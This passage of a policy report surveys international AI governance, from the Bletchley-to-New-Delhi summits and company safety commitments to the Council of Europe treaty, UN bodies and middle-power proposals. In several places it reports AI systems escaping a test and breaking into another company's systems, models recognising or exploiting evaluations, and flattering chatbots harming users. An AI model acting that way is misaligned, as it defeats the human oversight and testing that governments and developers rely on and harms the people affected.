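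Critics argue that Britain's closeness to the United States makes it reluctant to support anything Washington opposes. They can point to February 2025, when Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement and then renamed its institute. They can also cite the days before Burnham took office, when British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

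This goes too far as a general claim about British policy. Britain kept the tax and introduced the under-16s ban despite American pressure. Hours after Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, Burnham promised to seek common global principles and standards through the G20. That promise was easy to make, since he had not yet asked any American company to do anything.

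The criticism is more persuasive about frontier AI. Most of the companies that a British law on frontier models would cover are American, and AISI depends on their goodwill for early access to their models. The more valuable that access becomes, the more ministers risk by imposing duties that the companies or Washington dislike. There is no proof that this is why Britain has no such law. Ministers give other reasons, and they also want AI investment. The government would be unlikely to admit that it had dropped a measure to please Washington, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much this risk deters it.

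A bill giving AISI a legal right to test models before release would provide better evidence on both views. If the companies kept cooperating and Washington did not retaliate, ministers would have been too cautious. If access shrank, the critics would be right about the drawbacks of closeness to the United States, but the bill's opponents could also say ministers had been wise to wait.

Britain's dependence goes beyond frontier models. The health service, the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority, the police and the courts all use Amazon's cloud services. Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, recalls that after Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025, its officials lost access to their email accounts. Few people expect Washington to do the same to Britain, because the damage to American businesses would be enormous. But even a threat that Washington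 never carried out could affect British decisions. Henry Farrell, a political scientist whom Martin interviewed, advises smaller powers to find alternative suppliers where they can and to look for leverage of their own.

According to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026), business secretary Peter Kyle suggested in June 2026 that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the one Britain has with the United States. The agreements Britain and the EU reached at their November summit did not include one.

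## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi produce?

Relations with Washington also affected Britain's part in the international AI summits, which it started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. The four summits produced several declarations, a set of safety promises from AI companies and a regular scientific report, none of them legally binding. Three times as many countries signed the latest declaration as the first, but it contains much less about severe risks.

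| Summit | Main text | Countries that signed | Notable absences | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28, plus the EU | None of those attending | International AI Safety Report; the summit series |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27, plus the EU | China | Company safety commitments; institute network |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, UK | Platform for public-interest AI |
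| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87, plus the EU and a UN fund | Nigeria and Turkey, which had signed at Bletchley | Voluntary guides and shared tools |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak called the first summit to agree next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). He got the United States and China to sign the same warning. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because a model did not do what people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also mentioned less extreme concerns, including bias, privacy and the gap between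 rich and poor countries.

The signatories made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies in response, which could differ from country to country. The UK brought together a smaller group to discuss testing, a more sensitive subject. It included ten countries, the EU and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that governments and developers should work together. Four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

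The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit and tried to make these promises more specific. On the first day, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to set up the institute network, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

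China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had both signed at Bletchley.

The ministers wanted proposals for the thresholds ready to discuss in Paris. The statement that governments signed there nine months later contains no thresholds and does not mention the task. This was the most specific promise governments made at any of the summits, and it seems to have lapsed, though officials may have continued the work in private.

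### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies' promises in Seoul have lasted better. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Six were from middle powers: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE. Zhipu was the only Chinese company until February 2025, when MiniMax and 01.ai joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

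In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain how the company chose them and what it will do if a model reaches one. The company must assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Companies also agreed to assign staff and money to this work, report publicly on their progress and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

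Suppose a company's framework rules out any model that could help an untrained person make a nerve agent. Tests show that its new model can do this, so the company adds a filter and tests the model again. If testers can still get usable instructions, the company has promised not to release it. But the company set the threshold, picked the testers and decides whether the filter is good enough. It can also change its approach later, as long as it publicly explains why. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established way for anyone to validate such decisions before a release.

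The commitments also leave most middle powers in a weak position. Companies may keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. A company may choose to treat the British or Japanese government as a trusted actor too, but neither government can insist on it.

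Still, the commitments led to safety frameworks that outsiders can read and compare, although it is harder to tell whether companies follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers and notes that legislation now uses such frameworks as a point of reference.

### Why Britain would not sign in Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote French innovation. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement with its list of signatories. They set six priorities, which included widening access to AI, avoiding concentration of the market and limiting AI's effects on the environment. They announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on how much energy AI uses. In one short paragraph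 on trust and safety, they praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text.)

China signed the statement, but the United States and the UK refused. Vice-President JD Vance argued in Paris that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*.

The British government gave other reasons. Starmer's spokesperson said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, Reuters reported. A government spokesperson quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance. The government also thought it dealt too lightly with national security.

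The complaint about detail was fair, since the signatories committed themselves to very little. But a year later Britain and the United States both signed a declaration in New Delhi that was even vaguer and did not mention national security, so it is hard to believe that the wording was Britain's main objection in Paris. Starmer's government probably cared more about staying on good terms with a US administration that had been in office for three weeks, though ministers did not say so.

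### What Britain did in New Delhi

India wanted the benefits of AI to reach more of the world, and its summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. The summit also attracted a lot of money. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described the result as a $200 billion boost.

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries among the endorsers, and India's count of countries and organisations later rose from 89 to 91. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Israel and Iran, which suggests that it contained little to object to. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk", although it has a short passage on making AI secure and trustworthy. The governments mostly "take note" of things such as a charter on access to AI, a collection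 of successful uses and a guide to training workers, which does not commit them to adopting any of these.

Leading AI companies made separate voluntary pledges, including on data about how people use their models, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Narayan led the British delegation. Their message, set out in the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), was that AI would bring growth, jobs and better public services. They brought three projects from the AI for Development programme: a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, and an observatory on responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia. The £58 million in the announcement was Britain's total contribution to the programme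 since 2023, so it was not all new money. Lammy spoke of "robust and fair safety standards", but the announcement does not mention AISI, Britain's main asset in AI safety, which was the subject Britain had founded the summit series to address.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

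The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and its secretariat sits within AISI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, share the administrative work. More than 30 people write the report. Specialists review the early drafts, then an advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on the whole text. Governments nominate the panel's members. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* says the panel's seats went to the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

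The panel gives technical advice but cannot veto anything. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and they make no policy recommendations. Governments do not approve the text line by line, although they do this for the summaries of the UN's climate reports. That makes the report quicker to produce and harder for any one government to weaken, but it also means no government has formally accepted the findings.

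China, India and many middle powers nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. It commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Its absence matters politically, but the report still drew on American developers' expertise, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all among the reviewers.

The central problem for governments in the 2026 edition is an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about its harms. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release, which AISI and its counterparts depend on, had become less reliable because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. The report doesn't recommend any laws, but it describes how several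 imperfect safeguards can work better together and why countries also need to prepare for the failures that get past them.

The paper is cautious about international cooperation, though without it companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, and a model built in one country can do harm in another that had no say over it. Common rules limit what each country can decide for itself, leave less room to try different approaches and can take a long time to negotiate.

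One of the report's two weaknesses as a guide for ministers is that it goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and found that current systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Less than six months after it came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This was not a permanent loss of control, but a minister who read the report in August would have missed some of the most important evidence on the subject. Shorter updates, like the two Bengio's team published between the first two editions, partly solve this problem.

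The report has also become narrower while the summits have become broader. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The new edition omits these to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and leaves the wider effects to others, including a UN scientific panel that published preliminary findings in July 2026. This division of work is sensible, but governments now have to read both the report and the panel's findings.

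### Did the wider agenda weaken the series?

The agenda widened partly because each host had different interests. Britain wanted to promote its new safety institute and France its AI companies, while India wanted cheaper access to the technology. American pressure also contributed. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, it was the main reason safety talks moved into side rooms in Paris. But the British government was already calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, so France was probably already planning a different kind of summit.

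Critics think the series lost its purpose. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, felt that the Paris summit had moved away from risk towards "commercial opportunities". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Lawfare describes a similar turn towards prosperity in the G7 and warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to respond to a crisis hurriedly, without the trust or institutions they need. The declarations support the critics. Governments warned of catastrophe at Bletchley and promised thresholds in Seoul, but their New Delhi declaration did not use the word "risk".

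The argument for widening the agenda is that poorer countries have little reason to attend a meeting about the dangers of products they can barely afford. Three African countries signed at Bletchley and 12 signed in New Delhi. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He also wanted fair access to computing power and data. The foreword also addresses severe risks, mentioning thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach.

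This is a good reason to discuss development, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it. Britain invited only about 30 countries to Bletchley, so most of those that signed in New Delhi had never been asked to sign a safety declaration. China had already signed the one at Bletchley in 2023. A broad agenda did not win over the United States either. It refused to sign the Paris statement, and signed in New Delhi only when the text required almost nothing.

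A series devoted only to safety would probably have lost some poorer countries, and perhaps India as a host, which would be a serious loss if governments ever want rules that apply everywhere. But the hosts did not have to choose between broad participation and specific safety commitments. In Seoul, leaders discussed innovation and inclusion while smaller groups of governments and companies made specific promises about safety. Later hosts could have continued those smaller agreements alongside a broad declaration.

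### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, which are using AI for prosperity and progress, and making sure people use it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, will help shape the programme. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the Swiss government expects to spend nearly six million francs. The UAE is due to host in 2028.

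It is less clear what Switzerland wants countries to agree on. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and said it would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules. He also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). The official plan from August does not mention international law or a declaration for countries to sign.

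The Geneva summit will also have to compete with other meetings for ministers' time. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a G7 summit, the first UN dialogue on AI governance and several other large meetings within about six weeks in 2026. British ministers will be busier than most in 2027 because the UK holds the G20 presidency that year.

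## What can the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations do?

The AI summits have no permanent organisation, so each host can change the agenda. Governments also work on AI through four older bodies. The G7 has written a voluntary code for AI developers, and the OECD publishes companies' own reports on how they follow it. The Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty, though it excludes defence and lets governments decide how to deal with most private companies. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum open to every country, but no rules for developers.

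### The Hiroshima process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or headquarters, and its declarations are not legally binding. Members take turns to chair it for a year, so a middle power sets the agenda six years out of seven. Japan used its turn in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of October, the G7 had agreed principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

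The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as looking for risks before and after they release a system, publishing what it can and cannot do, protecting it from theft and helping people recognise content made by AI. The code is vaguer than the commitments that companies made in Seoul, because its actions don't include setting a level of risk at which developers would stop.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries based in Paris, handles the reporting. Its own AI principles, written in 2019, are not binding either. The G20 adopted principles drawn from them the same year, so China and India, which are not OECD members, also endorsed these ideas.

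Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire on how they apply the Hiroshima code. Its seven parts cover subjects such as finding risks, securing systems and handling incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The first reports came in April 2025 from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NEC and Fujitsu.

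The reports are more useful for comparing what companies claim than for finding out what they do. If a company writes that outside experts test each of its major models for hacking ability, readers can compare this with a rival that uses only its own staff, and can complain if the company later drops the practice. But they cannot tell whether the experts had two days or two months with the model unless the company says so.

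### What the G7 did at Evian

France hosted the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026. President Macron invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Brookings calls unprecedented. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as guests.

The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one on children's online safety, they called for chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, although officials had updated its reporting framework a month earlier.

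iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders also worked on a "trusted partners" scheme. Few details are public, and Brookings does not list it among the summit's outcomes. The summit opened three days after a US government order in June cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, so the scheme was probably about which countries could rely on access to American AI. If so, it would be valuable to the UK, Canada and Japan only if Washington could not drop a partner as abruptly as it issued that order. South Korea and Kenya would also want to know whether G7 guests could qualify.

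The United States chairs the G7 in 2027 and seems unlikely to make the Hiroshima process a priority. Japan and the OECD's staff can keep the reports going without attention from G7 leaders, though companies may put less effort into them.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and the UK is still a member. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature, and countries outside Europe can join. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

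Governments that join must make sure that AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must also have ways to assess risks and give people a remedy when a system violates their rights. For example, if a city council used AI to decide whose benefit claims to investigate, someone would have to check whether it might discriminate, both before and during its use. A claimant whose rights the system had seriously affected should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge the decision. Governments must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights.

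Each country appoints its own oversight body and reports to a conference of all the members. The conference can discuss a government's failings but cannot fine it.

A government does not have to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. An intelligence agency could therefore use a model to search intercepted messages without following the convention, but a police force that used the same model to investigate burglaries would normally have to follow it.

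The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of that condition, the treaty might cover tests like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out and breached another company. But the negotiators wrote the treaty to protect people's rights, and it does not specify how a developer should contain a dangerous model.

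**Private companies.** The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must address the risks either by applying the same duties or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government could argue that its existing consumer and data protection laws are enough. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, since private companies develop nearly all of it.

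Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026. The EU had ratified it a month earlier, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Canada, Japan, Iceland and Israel had signed but not ratified by mid-June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed under President Biden.

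The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the reference entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. In mid-June the Dutch database still listed no effective date for the EU, so the treaty evidently did not yet have five ratifications. If the fifth ratification came after August, the treaty could not take effect before 2027.

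The UK signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, but does not appear to have ratified it. Its ratification would matter more than it might seem, because the convention needs three Council members to ratify before it can take effect. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 member states, which do not ratify separately, so those three must come from the Council's other 19 members, of which the UK is one of the largest. Ratifying would also make it easier for British ministers to ask other governments to accept common rules, though it would not give AISI any power over developers.

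### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has 193 member states, including the United States and China, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can set up new bodies, but its resolutions on AI do not bind governments. The Security Council can bind them, but the US and China each have a veto there. The Council has held debates on AI but has not adopted a resolution on the use of AI in war.

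In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments, as recorded in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It reviews existing research and does not test models.

The United States forced a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members in February 2026 and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to Newsday. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who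 it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

Supporters of the United Nations' AI panel wanted different things from it, according to their statements after the vote in the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The British representative urged the panel to agree and publish rules on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements. China wanted it to concentrate on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use and govern AI.

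The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety. It documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. They decided not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel's report easier for governments with opposing views to accept, but leaves them to work out how to respond to its findings.

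### The Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

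The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. This suggests that rich countries will struggle to win a UN majority for safety rules unless they also offer help with capacity-building.

In his opening speech, published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres proposed common ways to test frontier systems, a fund to give poorer countries skills and computing power, and a pledge by companies not to offer AI to children without child-specific tests and independent oversight. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a network to share expertise. But the Dialogue ended with a summary by its chairs and no commitments from governments. It has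 a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went further and asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help implementing it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted it ready within a year. He also said countries should be more open about serious incidents and near misses so others could learn from them (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework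 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

The proposal was more modest than it sounded. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) also reports his argument for it, which is that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, although an attack using AI can reach either group.

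Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted small states to have more direct power over suppliers. She said governments should buy a company's models only if they get a "kill switch" to cut off the models in an emergency. The switch would protect Barbados from a model that caused harm, but not from losing access to a model it depended on.

The timetable is difficult. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the idea. The one-year deadline falls about six months after the last Dialogue session the General Assembly has approved, and governments have not yet given anyone a mandate to negotiate the text. Still, a voluntary framework does not need every government's consent. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly and could not stop the scientific panel there. The harder problem is that American and Chinese developers could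 ignore the finished framework.

### REAIM and military AI

Most of these efforts leave out military AI. The convention excludes defence, the Global Dialogue covers only civilian uses, and the Bridgetown summit avoided the subject. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in separate UN talks since 2014 but still cannot agree on how to define them. At the Security Council the day after the Bridgetown summit, Guterres repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

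The Netherlands and South Korea tried another approach in 2023, when they began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies, researchers and civil society groups. Participants discuss practical steps, such as how to keep people involved in decisions and how to check that a system complies with the laws of war, but they do not negotiate a treaty.

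The first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul, each produced a text that about 60 countries endorsed. The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its text. The UK signed, but the United States and China did not.

Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, compares the problem to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival armies would both be safer if each spent a year testing its targeting software before using it. If one waits, the other can gain an advantage by skipping the tests. Neither wants to be the only one to wait, so both skip them. A voluntary declaration does little to change this, because neither army can be sure the other is keeping its word. The US Department of War has decided that its forces should have the latest frontier models within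 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for the reviews REAIM recommends.

Middle powers brought 85 countries together at A Coruña but could not persuade most of them to sign a voluntary text. American and Chinese reluctance does not fully explain this, because at most two of the 50 countries that did not sign were superpowers. Ariga suggests that some of the others were unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop and did not want to endorse principles that might later cause trouble.

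Ariga thinks South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would do better to use their place in the supply chain. They provide chips or chip-making equipment that the US needs, and could press for common testing and record-keeping rules as a condition of joint projects. This would give them more influence than a declaration, if they were willing to risk a dispute with their main military ally.

The UK has a stake in such rules because it plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous military systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson argue that as it does so, it should make testing mandatory and help shape international standards. They also describe a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war.

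### Is the overlap useful?

| Body | Reach | Speed | Legal force | Part played by middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU; not China | Fast: about five months from the Hiroshima summit to the code | None | Six of the seven members; Japan began the Hiroshima process |
| OECD | 38 members, including the US but not China or India | Fairly slow: 15 months or so from the code to the reporting framework | None for its AI principles or reports | Most of the members |
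| Council of Europe | 46 members; other countries can join the treaty | Slow: about two years to negotiate, and still short of five ratifications in June 2026 | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Canada, Japan and the UK have signed |
| United Nations | 193 members, including the US and China | Slow: nearly two years from promising the Dialogue to holding it | None for the panel, Dialogue or proposed framework | Spain and Costa Rica led talks on the founding resolution; Estonia and El Salvador chaired the Dialogue |
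| REAIM | 85 countries in 2026, of which 35 signed | Three summits in three years | None | The Netherlands and South Korea led it; Spain hosted in 2026 |

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) defend having many international bodies work on AI governance. They analysed 327 documents on AI from the G20 and three regional organisations in Asia, the Pacific and Africa. All four emphasised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality, but proposed different ways to address them. On bias, for instance, the African Union wanted data that represents African cultures, while the Asia-Pacific forum, APEC, favoured trying out rules on a small scale. Turobov and colleagues conclude that countries can work together without identical rules.

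This is plausible, but the documents record what governments said they wanted. They cannot show that better data and small trials reduce bias equally well, or that anyone carried out either policy. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in national AI strategies. Countries often share priorities with others in their region, except the United States and China, neither of which grouped with any other country.

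Events in 2026 provide better evidence for overlap. When the G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their texts, the OECD still had a reporting system to run. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also give governments two sources of evidence, so one could continue if the other lost its funding or mandate. They are less independent of each other than they look, though, because Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel.

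As with bilateral agreements, the burden falls mainly on governments with too few specialists to attend every meeting. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, which Finlay (2026) wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes a fund to pay for poorer countries to attend. The fund would help with travel but would not give specialists more time.

Overlap is also wasteful when each body writes its own definitions. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records in Toronto. If one body counts this as a cyberattack, another as a loss of control and a third as a privacy breach, nobody can easily tell whether such incidents are becoming more common. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to build a common minimum standard from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. At a Brookings meeting in July,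 one speaker similarly thought the UN should coordinate other institutions rather than write new frameworks.

The OECD already has a classification of AI incidents, so the UN could start by recommending it. China and India might object that they had no part in writing it. But both countries accepted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 after the G20 turned them into its own text, and the UK could try the same with the classification when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

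## Can middle powers win binding rules on frontier AI without the United States and China?

Middle powers made three attempts to agree common rules for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway led the first, Burnham announced the second at the UN a day later, and France organised the third in November. None has produced a binding rule. These governments can pass laws about models sold and used in their own countries, as the EU already has, but most have almost no power over how American and Chinese companies build and test a model before its release.

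### The incidents behind the diplomacy

Governments have discussed losing control of AI since the Bletchley summit, mostly as a future possibility. In July 2026 it happened, to a limited extent, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Meta then reported a break-in by one of its own models. The next victim could easily be in a country with no frontier developers. If a model broke into a hospital's systems in Oslo, the Norwegian police could investigate, but the developer's staff and records would probably be in California.

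By the time leaders met at the UN in September, such incidents had become a standard argument for common rules. The UN's scientific panel warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants much tighter control of AI, issued the statement in response to the week's events. On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Clément Delangue, head of the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. They and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

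The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, so rules that require developers to test models would also need to cover how securely they run those tests and how quickly they warn others when something goes wrong.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published the Nordic initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement of under 300 words. The leaders who signed it ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability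 threshold.

News coverage made the Call sound stronger than it is. According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the leaders urged "binding safety measures". They did ask for mandatory testing, but they asked companies for it, and only governments can make testing mandatory for all companies. None of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring it.

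The proposed institution is the most ambitious part. Suppose its members agreed to meet whenever a model could take over a well-defended company network without human help. Somebody would first have to test for that ability in a way the members trusted, which the institute network has found difficult even with simpler tests. The developer would then have to disclose the result, or let an outsider do so. If the members decided the model was too dangerous to develop further, they would need the developer's government to stop the work. The signatories ask only that UN members "explore" the idea, so they have not had to settle how these steps would work.

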